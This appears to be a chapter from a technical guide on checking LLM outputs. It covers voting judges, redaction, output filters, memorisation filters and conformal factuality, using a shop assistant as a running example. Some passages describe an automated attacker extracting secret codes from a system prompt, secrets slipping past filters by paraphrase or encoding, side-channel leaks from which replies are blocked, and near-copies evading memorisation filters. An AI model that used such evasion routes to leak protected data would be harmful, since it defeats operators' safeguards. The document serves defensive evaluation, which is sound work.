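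| Action | Loss if bad | Cost if good | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Redact | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8*p* |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |

Redacting a bad reply still causes some loss because the filter may remove the wrong words or leave enough detail to identify the stranger. Passing is best until *p* reaches 2/92, or about 0.022, where 100*p* equals 2 + 8*p*. Redacting is then best until *p* reaches 8/18, or about 0.44, where 2 + 8*p* equals 10 − 10*p*. Above that, the shop should block the reply.

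The shop switches from passing replies to redacting them early because a leak is so much worse than a missing number. If the loss from a leak were 1,000 instead of 100, the switch would come at about 0.002. If the software could not redact, the shop would start blocking at about 0.09 and lose many good replies that redaction saves.

For a flagged reply, *p* should be the filter's precision. With these figures, the shop should block the reply if precision is 60%, but redact it if precision falls to about 13% because strangers' numbers are rarer. The filter and the flagged text could be identical in both cases. The choice also depends on how well redaction works. If removing the number eliminated all risk, redacting would be better than blocking at every value of *p* below 1.

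The same rule covers sending the reply to an employee for review. If a review always costs 3 and the employee is always right, review is the best action when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.7. That range includes some replies that the shop would otherwise have blocked.

The weak point is the estimate of *p*. A judge's score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the reply is bad only if the judge is well calibrated. A judge that performs close to chance barely changes *p*, and if no verdict would change the action, the shop can skip the judge. False alarms also add up when the shop runs several checks on one reply.

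### Generating another reply

The application can also discard a reply and ask for a new one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, studied a version of this in which a model writes an answer and *n* copies of a judge assess it independently. If at least *k* approve, the application delivers the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one.

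The method works because voting magnifies a small difference. Let *b* be the share of answers that are bad before any check, *P*(good) the chance that a good answer gets enough votes, and *P*(bad) the same chance for a bad one. Among delivered answers, the share that are bad is

*b* × *P*(bad) ÷ [*b* × *P*(bad) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(good)]

Watts and Sokol tried this on a mathematics problem in which the user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave in or made another mistake 62 times out of 100. A single judge, using the same model, approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six judges and a threshold of three votes, those rates become 95% and 11%, and the formula predicts that 15.5% of delivered answers will be wrong. In the experiment, the model wrote 2,405 answers before the judges had approved 1,000, and 15.6% of those were wrong. Each delivered answer cost 6.6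 times as much as an unchecked one.

The paper gives the threshold as four votes, but this appears to be a mistake. With four, the formula predicts about 4% wrong answers and far more rejections than the researchers saw. With three, it reproduces their published predictions for this experiment and for a second one, in which a customer service assistant had to protect a password. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 11 of 50 sample replies (22%) without voting, and in 3.2% of delivered replies with voting. The improvement was a little smaller than these figures suggest, because only about 15% of the replies in the experiment itself were bad before the vote.

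More judges and a better threshold should reduce failures further. Watts and Sokol estimate that each tenfold reduction adds 10 to 13 times the cost of an unchecked answer, and they extrapolate this trend to one failure in a trillion at 109 to 160 times that cost. The extrapolation is not a convincing forecast because they fitted it to at most 100 sampled answers per task, too few to reveal a rare bad answer that judges happen to like. Their proof also requires some good answer to have a higher approval rate than every bad one, which they acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee when there are so many possible answers.

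The condition is most likely to fail when the judges share the writer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that models often repeated the same confident error when asked again, and ten copies of a judge that makes the same error will all approve it. A judge with access to the order database helps the shop more than extra votes from a judge without it.

Telling the model what was wrong can make a retry more likely to succeed. Verma and colleagues took 426 outputs that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a set of eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Retrying without feedback raised 49.1% of them to the threshold. When a separate safety-tuned model received the scores and rewrote the outputs, 96.9% reached the threshold, but usefulness, as rated by GPT-5.2 on a five-point scale, fell from 4.70 to 3.65. When the original model revised its own outputs with the same feedback,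 usefulness stayed high at 4.78, but only 60.3% reached the threshold.

Much of the gap between self-repair and plain retrying came from three qualities, transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of all outputs had initially failed. Without those three, plain retrying succeeded in 79.8% of cases and self-repair in 86.6%. The scoring system also supplied the feedback, so some of the gain may come from text that suits the scorer. For a shop that needs a correct delivery date, a plain retry may work almost as well as self-repair.

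### An output filter under attack

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of a simple filter against a persistent attacker. The researchers put three secret codes in the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. A second AI system then tried to extract the codes, learning from each reply and sending ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The researchers come from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

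The comparison covered nine configurations, including one with no defence. Five relied on a single measure other than an output filter, such as a written rule against revealing secrets or a screen for suspicious input. All five failed badly, between round 39 and round 277. Several had looked strong after 25 rounds, which is a good reason to distrust short tests.

Deep and colleagues tested an output filter, a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. They tested it alone and combined with all the other defences, running each version three times with 5,000 attacks per run. Neither version leaked, and they report the result as zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. That total is probably per version, since all six runs would make 30,000.

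The zero shows that the filter reliably did what its code specified, which is valuable, but it does not show that no secrets leaked. The scoring program searched for leaks in much the same way as the filter did, by looking for exact pieces of text. If the filter blocks every reply that contains such a piece, the scorer has nothing left to find. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could pass the filter and still count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check that responds to meaning.

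They also removed the filter from the combined defence and ran 5,000 more attacks, of which 23 produced a leak. The worst scored 0.10 on a scale where each exposed code counts for 0.30, so none contained a complete code. The leaks revealed the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. The other defences evidently prevented serious leaks in that run, and the filter's measured benefit was stopping minor ones.

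Every message in the experiment came from the attacker, so it did not measure the false positive rate, which is how often the filter blocks replies to honest users. That rate could be high for an application whose system prompt contains text that customers are meant to read. If the shop puts its returns policy in the prompt, a filter like this may block the assistant whenever it quotes the policy correctly. Searching only for the secret codes would avoid that problem. Keeping the codes out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also advise, would make the search unnecessary.

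A filter can also leak information about the text it protects, because a user who can see which replies are blocked learns something about that text. Deep and colleagues observed similar leaks from changes in the model's refusals. One visible yes or no reveals at most one bit of information, but a patient user can collect many. Asterisks in a redacted reply reveal where the sensitive text was, and a longer wait can reveal that the application discarded a first attempt.

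The GOV.UK developers considered an error message that named the rule an answer had broken, but chose a general one. The general message reveals less, but it doesn't tell honest users what to change. Applications can also slow attempts to probe the rules, though not stop them, by limiting how many attempts a person gets and returning the same message whatever the reason for a refusal.

### When a perfect check is impossible

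The secret-code filter found exact text perfectly but was unreliable at the job people wanted it for. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a theorem about when a check can be perfect. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as a program that sees the prompt and the output and either blocks or passes the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program, given any string, always finishes and correctly reports whether the policy forbids it.

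The theorem applies to a generator that can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some random choices. For such a generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

A program that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They can run the generator on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces the string, as it eventually must, and then give the guard the prompt and the string. Because the guard is exact, its answer is correct, so this procedure is a program that decides the policy. An exact guard therefore cannot exist if no program can decide the policy.

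When a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard. A guard that blocks every forbidden string must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Policies about what code will do are the clearest example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program might run a long calculation and delete the shop's order records if the calculation ever finishes. To determine whether that program is harmful, a guard would have to determine whether the calculation stops. No guard can do this correctly for every program, however good the model behind it. Nor can any guard perfectly enforce a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and nothing else.

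The theorem has important exceptions, which Amer and colleagues set out:

- A policy that forbids a list of phrases is decidable, and so is one that forbids any pattern of the kind that simple text filters search for.
- If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and an exact guard exists in principle as an enormous list. No general method can build that list for an undecidable policy and any given length.
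- If every program the model writes must stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a guard can find out what the program does by running it in isolation.
- A monitor that sees each action before it happens, and can stop it, can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly.

Every commercial model has a maximum output length, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any of them, but it still gives buyers a reason to question a supplier's guarantee that a filter will stop all harmful code and block no harmless code. The supplier should explain which exception makes that possible. The monitor is the most useful exception because it only has to check what a program is about to do, which is easy, rather than work out in advance everything the program will do, which is impossible. The shop, for example, can refuse every request to delete an order even though it can't judge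 every possible script.

The theorem concerns the number of mistakes a guard makes, regardless of how often they occur. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no customer will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that lets no forbidden output through and blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. This guard passes a long enough finite list of permitted outputs and blocks everything else. They give no general way to find the list, but because one always exists, the theorem isn't evidence that real filters perform badly.

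A filter's low average error rate is a poor guide to risk when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the filter performs for everyone else.

A decidable policy can still be the wrong policy. For example, the shop could forbid every phone number except its own and the customer's. Ordinary code could enforce that rule exactly for numbers written in digits, but a number spelled out in words would pass. Developers have to choose a rule that code can check and then assess how far it falls short of what they wanted.

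### A guarantee without a perfect check

A check can still guarantee some things if developers accept that it will reject some good answers. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Arvind and colleagues, 2024) proposes VALID, a method that limits how likely an assistant is to give any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

VALID uses two models. A large general model writes the answer. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, then assigns a probability to that answer without seeing the user's prompt. If the general model found the answer far more likely than the guide did, the application rejects it and tries again, up to *T* times, before declining to reply. It accepts an answer *y* of *N* tokens, written in response to prompt *x*, only if

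*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

Here *L* is the general model's probability, *G* is the guide's, and *k* sets how much disagreement the application tolerates. The guarantee follows almost at once. On any one attempt, the chance of writing *y* and having it accepted is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), because otherwise the application would reject it. With *T* attempts, the chance is at most *T* times as large:

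probability of delivering *y* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of words by an attacker can raise the limit. For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens, with *k* = 3 and one attempt, the limit is about 1 in 10^22 if the guide gives the tokens an average probability of 1%. For an on-topic answer of the same length with an average of 20%, the formula gives a number above 1, which places no restriction on the answer. The method therefore needs a guide that gives off-topic answers much lower probabilities than on-topic ones.

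Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the general model and a guide about one fortieth of its size. Their forbidden answers came from a set of questions about other subjects. With a single attempt, they could cap the probability of every answer in that set at 1 in 100,000, but doing so rejected 15% of acceptable medical answers. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections at the more tolerant settings of *k* and loosened the guarantee by only a factor of five.

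Whether 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on traffic. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year, so a determined group of users could obtain one particular forbidden answer up to 3,150 times. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper with the same title, suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion if a service of that size can tolerate one off-topic answer a year.

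That limit applies to each forbidden answer separately, so the chance of getting at least one of them is bounded only by the sum of their limits. With 1,000 forbidden answers at 1 in a billion each, that sum allows up to 315 a year, and there are far more than 1,000 ways to answer an off-topic question. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the full sum, so they certify a finite test set as an approximation.

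The guarantee also covers only the subject of an answer. A guide trained on medical text can give false medical advice a high probability. In the parcel case, a guide trained on delivery messages would give any particular phone number a low probability, so VALID would be about as likely to reject the courier's real number as the stranger's.

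## Redaction of sensitive text

Redaction software has to find the parts of a response that the reader should not see and replace them. It can do one of these tasks well and the other badly.

Suppose a contractor who maintains the shop's label printers asks its internal assistant why the labels have stopped. The assistant replies:

> The label printer stopped because our courier key, ck_live_7Qm2xT9vLr4B, reached its daily limit. Priya Nair set that limit in March. She is the only night manager at the Leith depot and is back from surgery on Monday.

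The contractor needs the first sentence without the API key. An API key is a kind of password for programs, and anyone who has this one can book deliveries at the shop's expense. The reply also names an employee and reveals that she has had an operation. Even if her name were removed, anyone who knows the depot could work out who she is from her job.

### Finding the sensitive parts

The key is the easiest item to find because it has a fixed form. A regular expression, a short formula that describes a pattern of characters, can match "ck_live_" followed by twelve letters or digits. Some identifiers also contain a checksum, a character or two that a program can calculate from the others. The last digit of a payment card number is a checksum, and only one in ten random numbers of the same length has the right one, so checking it removes about 90% of the false alarms that long order numbers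 would cause.

In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines patterns, a model that recognises names, and a database of the company's projects and terms. They used synthetic prompts, but the same detectors could run on responses. The full system caught 70% of the 60 prompts that contained personal data. Without the patterns it caught 15%, while removing either of the other two components made no difference.

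The extra components made results worse in a second test, on about 50 invented business scenarios. The full system and the patterns alone both caught 15 of the 22 unsafe cases, but the full system wrongly flagged 22 of the 28 harmless ones, while the patterns alone flagged 14. The main cause was the database, which flagged company terms in harmless sentences. The paper's headline claim of fewer than 12% false positives does not fit this result.

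The shop can also compare the reply with a list of its own secrets, as the filter tested by Deep and colleagues did. This finds a key whatever its format and rarely raises a false alarm. Instead of keeping another copy of every key, the filter can store fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the keys that nobody can practically turn back into them. To check a reply, it should first remove spaces and line breaks, then calculate the fingerprint of each long string and look for a match.

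Names have no fixed form, so finding them usually takes a trained model. A named-entity recogniser labels each word as the beginning of a name, the continuation of one or neither. In the printer reply, "Priya" begins a person's name, "Nair" continues it and "set" does neither. These models are small and fast, but they can mistake one kind of name for another. For example, "John Hancock Center" contains a person's name but refers to a building.

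That example comes from *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 35 detectors on 200 documents. The researchers, who work for the network security company A10 Networks, marked some text as mandatory to redact, such as API keys, and some as contextual, meaning its sensitivity depends on the situation. Their score is roughly the amount of mandatory text a detector covers, divided by the number of mandatory items plus penalties for redacting too much. A perfect redaction scores 1.

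Large general models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a specialised model, scored 0.58, as did the best detector built on BERT, an older type of language model. The best of the GLiNER family of compact entity recognisers scored 0.47. On the excerpts that both human participants and the large models worked on, the models averaged 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77.

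These scores are weak evidence about the night manager, because the benchmark normally gives no credit for redacting contextual items. Brynjólfsson and colleagues had a good reason for this, since people disagree about which of these items to redact. Their 85 participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but redacted only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some removed nearly all of these and others hardly any. A developer therefore cannot rely on common sense for such cases and has to write a rule, such as one that bars contractors from learning anything about an employee's health. A language model can then apply that rule to the whole reply.

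A general safety classifier, which many companies already use to screen for harmful content, is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) tested two on answers containing "semantic sensitive information", which covers private attributes such as religion, damaging claims about people or organisations, and dangerous falsehoods. Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 score of 0.01 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B averaged 0.17. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. Such classifiers mostly flag things like threats and instructions for crimes, and a sentence about an employee's operation contains neither.

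Redacting a response piece by piece is a fairly recent idea in safety research. In 2024, the usual defence was to train a model to refuse a whole request. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring every token instead, using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. One component produces a signal when the text appears harmful, and another combines this signal with the hidden states of neighbouring tokens to decide which tokens to redact. The paper reported an F1 above 0.9, though for harmful content rather than private data. A company that reaches its model through a supplier's service usually can't use this method because it has no access to the hidden states, whereas all the detectors in RedactionBench work on ordinary text.

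An application will probably need several detectors to find all the sensitive text in the printer reply. Each detector returns the start and end positions of the sensitive spans it finds, and the application merges any that overlap. It then replaces the spans from the end of the text backwards, so that a change in length doesn't shift the positions of the spans still to be replaced.

### Choosing a replacement

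Suppose the detectors have found the key, the name and the job. The contractor could then read any of these versions:

| Method | Delivered text |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The label printer stopped because our courier key, reached its daily limit. set that limit in March. She is and is back from surgery on Monday. |
| Typed placeholders | The label printer stopped because our courier key, [API_KEY], reached its daily limit. [PERSON] set that limit in March. She is [JOB] and is back from surgery on Monday. |
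| Consistent substitutes | The label printer stopped because our courier key, ck_live_000000000000, reached its daily limit. Anna Berg set that limit in March. She is a shift manager at the Derby depot and is back from surgery on Monday. |
| Rewriting | The label printer stopped because the courier key reached its daily limit. The colleague who set the limit will raise it on Monday. |

Deletion reveals the least about the missing text, but it often leaves broken sentences. When the remaining words form a grammatical sentence, the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

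Typed placeholders keep sentences grammatical and show the contractor what kind of information is missing, so she can ask for it if she needs it. Numbering them, as in [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], also lets a reader follow who did what. But the labels reveal the type of the missing text as well as its position, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct it.

Consistent substitutes are invented values, each replacing the same real value wherever it appears. The text reads naturally, and a program that expects a name or a key in a certain format will still accept it. If the application keeps a table of the substitutions, it can restore the real values for an authorised reader, but the table needs as much protection as the originals. Substitutes suit test data better than messages to people, because they are false and a reader may believe them. The contractor may ring Derby and ask for the invented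 Anna Berg. If Derby does have a female shift manager, the reply has spread a false story about her health.

Rewriting sensitive text with a language model can remove a clue along with the sentence that contained it, and the result reads well. However, it replaces text the application has already checked with new model output, which may contain mistakes or lose useful detail.

*CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to redact sensitive text, rewriting it and replacing it with placeholders. The researchers trained two copies of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on reports about computer attacks. They used questions and answers about software flaws for one copy and descriptions of attack techniques for the other. They then prompted each copy with fragments of its training text and counted how many of the sensitive items in that text it reproduced exactly.

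CTIGuardian refuses suspicious prompts and has a second model rewrite whatever the first one produces. With GPT-4o mini in that role, it reduced the share of sensitive items that leaked as follows:

| Type of data | Software flaws: before | Software flaws: after | Attack techniques: before | Attack techniques: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 0% | 12.15% | 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 0% | 12.90% | 0% |
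| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.92% | 1.37% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 1.92% | 18.46% | 1.37% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 6.67% | 20.43% | 5.38% |

The baseline was Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that combines patterns with entity recognition and inserts typed placeholders. It left more of every type of sensitive data unredacted than CTIGuardian did. Presidio was reliable on addresses and domains in their usual form but did poorly on port numbers and software versions, which are short strings of digits with few words nearby to identify them. It also missed some disguised addresses, such as one beginning "192(.)168", although the researchers had added patterns for other disguises.

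The choice of model also mattered. With Mistral-7B instead of GPT-4o mini, CTIGuardian still removed all the IP and email addresses, but 7.69% of the port numbers and 9.68% of the software versions leaked from the first model.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Presidio, because only CTIGuardian could refuse a prompt before the model answered. Some of CTIGuardian's advantage may come from those refusals rather than from better redaction. The percentages also seem to come from small counts. The three figures for port numbers from the first model (19.23%, 7.69% and 1.92%) match 10, 4 and 1 out of 52. Some of the matches may not be leaks, since port 80 is the standard port for web traffic and a model could mention it without having memorised anything.

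Presidio preserved more of the original wording. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, its output scored 98% on both datasets, while CTIGuardian with GPT-4o mini scored 82% and 72%. But a tool that misses a secret also scores well on BLEU, because it leaves the text unchanged. The examples that Batan Arachchige and colleagues gave their redactor to imitate show more clearly how rewriting can remove useful information. One begins with a warning that Adobe software before version 10.2.3 and after version 10.2.5 has a critical flaw. The redacted warning refers only to Adobe software versions, without the numbers someone would need to decide whether to update a computer.

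### What a reader can still work out

A text can still reveal sensitive information after a redactor removes every name and number. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, ICLR 2026) tests for this by counting facts instead of words. Jeon and colleagues collected 514 human-written texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 187 security policies, such as one that keeps instructors' names confidential. With the help of a language model, they listed 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could infer from one of the texts, and marked which policies each proposition violated.

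In each test, a model received a text and a policy and produced a redacted version. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which facts a reader could still infer. Masking removed individual words or phrases, while rewriting let the model rephrase the whole text. In the third method, the model rewrote its own rewritten text. The averages for the eleven models were:

| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts preserved |
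|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.6% | 79.1% |
| One rewrite | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Two rewrites | 67.2% | 54.2% |

The first rewrite removed nearly 19 percentage points more of the sensitive facts than masking did, but lost about 16 points of the other facts. The second removed another 8 points of the sensitive facts and lost another 9 of the others, so it is worthwhile only where a leak does more harm than a missing fact. The most thorough combination, GPT-5-mini with two rewrites, removed only 80.9% of the sensitive facts and preserved 37.6% of the rest. Better models made little difference to masking, probably because the words around a mask still convey most of the information.

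These results are probably worse than an organisation would get on ordinary replies. The researchers chose texts with sensitive content that depends on context, and some of their policies cover almost everything of interest in an email, such as all strategic business information. The emails have also been public for years, so GPT-4.1-mini may have memorised some and marked a fact as inferable because it had seen the original. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

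The same problem affects identity. In one of the Enron emails, the sender asks for help financing a 134-apartment complex in San Marcos, with the land purchase due to close in mid-January. Without the signature, a colleague could probably still tell who wrote it.

Clues like these can identify someone in combination even when each one fits many people. Suppose the shop has 3,000 employees, of whom one in 50 works at the Leith depot. If a fifth of those work nights and one in twelve of the night staff is a manager, the number of people who fit all three clues is

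3,000 × 1/50 × 1/5 × 1/12 = 1

A detector that checks "Leith", "night" and "manager" separately could reasonably pass all three. Language models also make it easier for a stranger to exploit such clues. Suleymanov and colleagues cite 2024 research that found models could accurately infer people's location, income and political views from ordinary text, even after redaction removed the standard identifiers.

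The risk depends on what the reader already knows. Priya's colleagues would recognise her from her shift alone, while the contractor might have to search the company's website. A realistic test would give a capable model the redacted reply, along with whatever the real reader could look up, and ask it to name the person. The redaction has failed if the model can name them, but even if it can't, a better model or a better-informed reader might.

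Removing what a sentence reveals about someone is often easier than hiding who it is about. If the reply no longer mentions the surgery, the contractor learns only that the Leith depot has a night manager, which does little harm. Removing the sensitive detail is usually the better approach inside a company, where people can identify one another from a few details.

Redaction is harder for services that stream their replies, because a later sentence can make an earlier one sensitive. "Priya Nair set that limit in March" seems harmless until the next sentence mentions her operation. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text in pieces, it removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when it had the whole text. It also preserved more of the other facts when given pieces, so part of the difference may be that it redacted less overall.

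### Passages copied from training data

An application can look for memorised text by comparing the model's output with the training data, much as the shop compares a reply with its list of keys. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* and showed how text gets past it.

During generation, whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears in the training data, the filter sets that token's probability to zero, so the model has to continue with a different one. Searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that all start as zeros. To store a sequence, a program calculates several table positions from it and changes the bits there to ones. To look up a sequence, the program calculates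 its positions in the same way and checks whether they all hold ones. A stored sequence always passes this test, but a new sequence occasionally passes by chance.

The table took up 1.6 gigabytes, instead of the 40.5 needed to include every sequence, because it left out sequences that are not repeated in the training data. It can therefore miss a passage that appears only once, such as a private letter.

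Even for the sequences in the table, blocking exact copies did not stop near copies. When the filter blocked a token, the models sometimes produced a close equivalent, such as "&" for "and", and then continued with the original passage. They also slightly changed spelling, punctuation and spacing. In the worst case, counting near copies doubled the number of memorised passages that Ippolito and colleagues found.

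Ordinary users can evade a filter by accident. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters with public code. It stopped Copilot from reproducing a well-known function from the video game Quake. But when the researchers gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function with French names and the filter didn't block it. A French programmer might choose such names anyway.

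A developer cannot solve the problem by adding every near copy to the table. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Most of these are nonsense that no model would produce, so the researchers developed a method that searches only for the likely ones.

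Cooper and colleagues found that exact matching can greatly understate the risk. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing with the exact text and at least a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or a close variant. For OLMo 2 32B, a larger open model, the share of Wikipedia passages they classed as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when they included near copies. In some cases the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near copy was over 85%, so a filter for exact matches would have blocked nothing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a model can memorise many versions of one passage at once, differing only in details such as a comma or a semicolon.

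Looser matching catches more of these versions, but it also catches coincidences. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on a collection of Python functions with a reference model that had less exposure to them. The first model reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2%. The extra training therefore probably did not cause most of the matches, since there are a limited number of natural ways to write a short function. A filter that blocked all the matches would often block code that the model had not copied.

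*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a system that combines exact matching with rewriting. Once a response is complete, BloomScrub uses a Bloom filter to find copied passages. A language model rewrites them, and the system checks the result again. If a long copied passage remains after a set number of attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

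On a set of news articles, the longest copied passage fell from 542 characters to 54, compared with 73 for the token-blocking filter. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 47.9% to 47.8%, whereas token blocking reduced it to 45.0%. With the option to refuse, Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that no exact quotation from any text in the table gets through if it is longer than a chosen length. A close paraphrase could still pass, as could a quotation from a text missing from the table.

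Exact matching works better for redacting keys than prose, because a key with one wrong character is usually useless, while a sentence about Priya's surgery reveals just as much if one word is replaced with a synonym. But exact matching also misses a key that has been changed in a way the reader can reverse, such as by adding a hyphen after every character.

### Checking the rewriter

BloomScrub's second check is important for any system that rewrites replies, because the rewriter is also a language model and its output is as untrusted as the original.

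Suleymanov and colleagues' system, SemSIEdit, includes such a check. A model drafts an answer under instructions to avoid sensitive content. An evaluator, also a language model, then lists any sensitive passages, and an editor rewrites them. The evaluator checks the new version, and this repeats for up to three rounds. Across 13 models, the share of answers with sensitive content fell from 78% without protection to 51%. Utility, which a model judge scored from 0 to 10 for relevance, correctness and completeness, fell from 6.04 to 5.45. The questions came from a benchmark designed to provoke sensitive content, so a normal service should expect much lower leakage rates.

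The instructions alone reduced leakage to 0.55 and utility to 5.55, so the editing rounds contributed only 0.04 of the total 0.27 reduction in leakage. With those rounds, the process used two to four times as much computing as an ordinary answer. Developers should probably try better instructions first and add an editor only if it improves results on their own data.

Editing did not reduce leakage for some models. Leakage from GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-20B did not change, and leakage from Llama-3.3-8B rose from 0.23 under the instructions alone to 0.27 after editing. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 26.5% to 16.5% over two rounds, then worsened to 19.0% in the third. An application should therefore keep the best version it has found, which may not be the last.

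Suleymanov and colleagues also report that GPT-5 made its answers safer by adding explanation, while less capable models mostly deleted text. Their results for each round suggest that the instructions caused most of this difference. GPT-5's average answer grew from 1,202 to 1,446 characters under the instructions, then shrank to 1,393 during editing. Llama-3.3-70B's average answer fell from 1,479 to 436 under the instructions, then to 394 during editing.

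A rewriter can also add information that was not in the original. Jeon and colleagues listed 4,460 statements from texts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten and found that 150 of them (3.4%) had no support in the originals. The 150 include harmless changes, such as replacing the name "Patti" with "Alice". A more serious addition appears in the rewritten printer reply, which promises that a colleague will raise the limit on Monday, although the original said only that Priya would be back that day. The contractor might wait for something that nobody has agreed to do.

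To reduce these risks, the shop should use its patterns and list of secrets to remove the key before the rewriter receives the text. Otherwise, if another company runs the rewriter, the shop would be sending that company a working key. After the rewrite, the application should run its detectors again and check that the original reply supports every statement in the new one. If either check fails, it can deliver only the sentences that pass. Here it would drop the promise about Monday, and the contractor would read that the printer stopped because the courier key reached its daily limit.

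## Removing unreliable claims from an answer

The last check on the printer reply removed a promise that the original text did not support. An application can check any answer in a similar way by scoring each statement for reliability and removing those with low scores. This method removes statements that may be false, which models produce because they guess, while redaction mostly removes true statements that the reader should not see.

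Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about a coffee grinder, and it replies:

> The grinder has steel burrs and a two-year guarantee. The manufacturer launched it in March 2021, and the lid is dishwasher-safe.

The manufacturer actually launched it in May 2021. If the shop blocked the whole reply because of the wrong month, the customer would also lose three correct facts.

### Splitting and scoring

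A language model first splits the reply into claims, short statements that someone could check one at a time. This reply contains four. The application then scores each claim. It can ask a model how confident it is in the claim, or generate several more answers to the same question and count how many include the claim. It can also compare the claim with documents it has retrieved, often using an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

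Counting how often a claim is repeated works badly for mistakes that a model makes consistently. Comparing claims with documents can also fail if it measures only text similarity, because a page that gives a launch date of May 2021 closely resembles a claim that gives it as March 2021.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on biographies. A small entailment model did at least as well as language models that rated their own confidence in each claim. It used about 3% of the computing a 20-billion-parameter language model needed for the same amount of text. Larger language models were not consistently better scorers than smaller ones, so the shop may not need an expensive one.

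### Calibrating the threshold

The application keeps the claims that score above a threshold, and a model joins them into readable text. If developers guess the threshold, they cannot know how many false claims will get through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) solves this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses checked examples to limit a system's error rate, even when its scores are poor.

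The shop would start with a sample of real questions and the assistant's answers to them. Employees mark every claim in these calibration answers as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the shop then finds the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is correct. If the grinder reply were in the sample, its claims might look like this:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The burrs are steel | 0.95 | Yes |
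| The guarantee lasts two years | 0.88 | Yes |
| The manufacturer launched it in March 2021 | 0.62 | No |
| The lid is dishwasher-safe | 0.55 | Yes |

The lowest threshold that removes the false date is 0.62, which also removes the true claim about the lid. This answer's value is therefore 0.62, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims has a value of 0.

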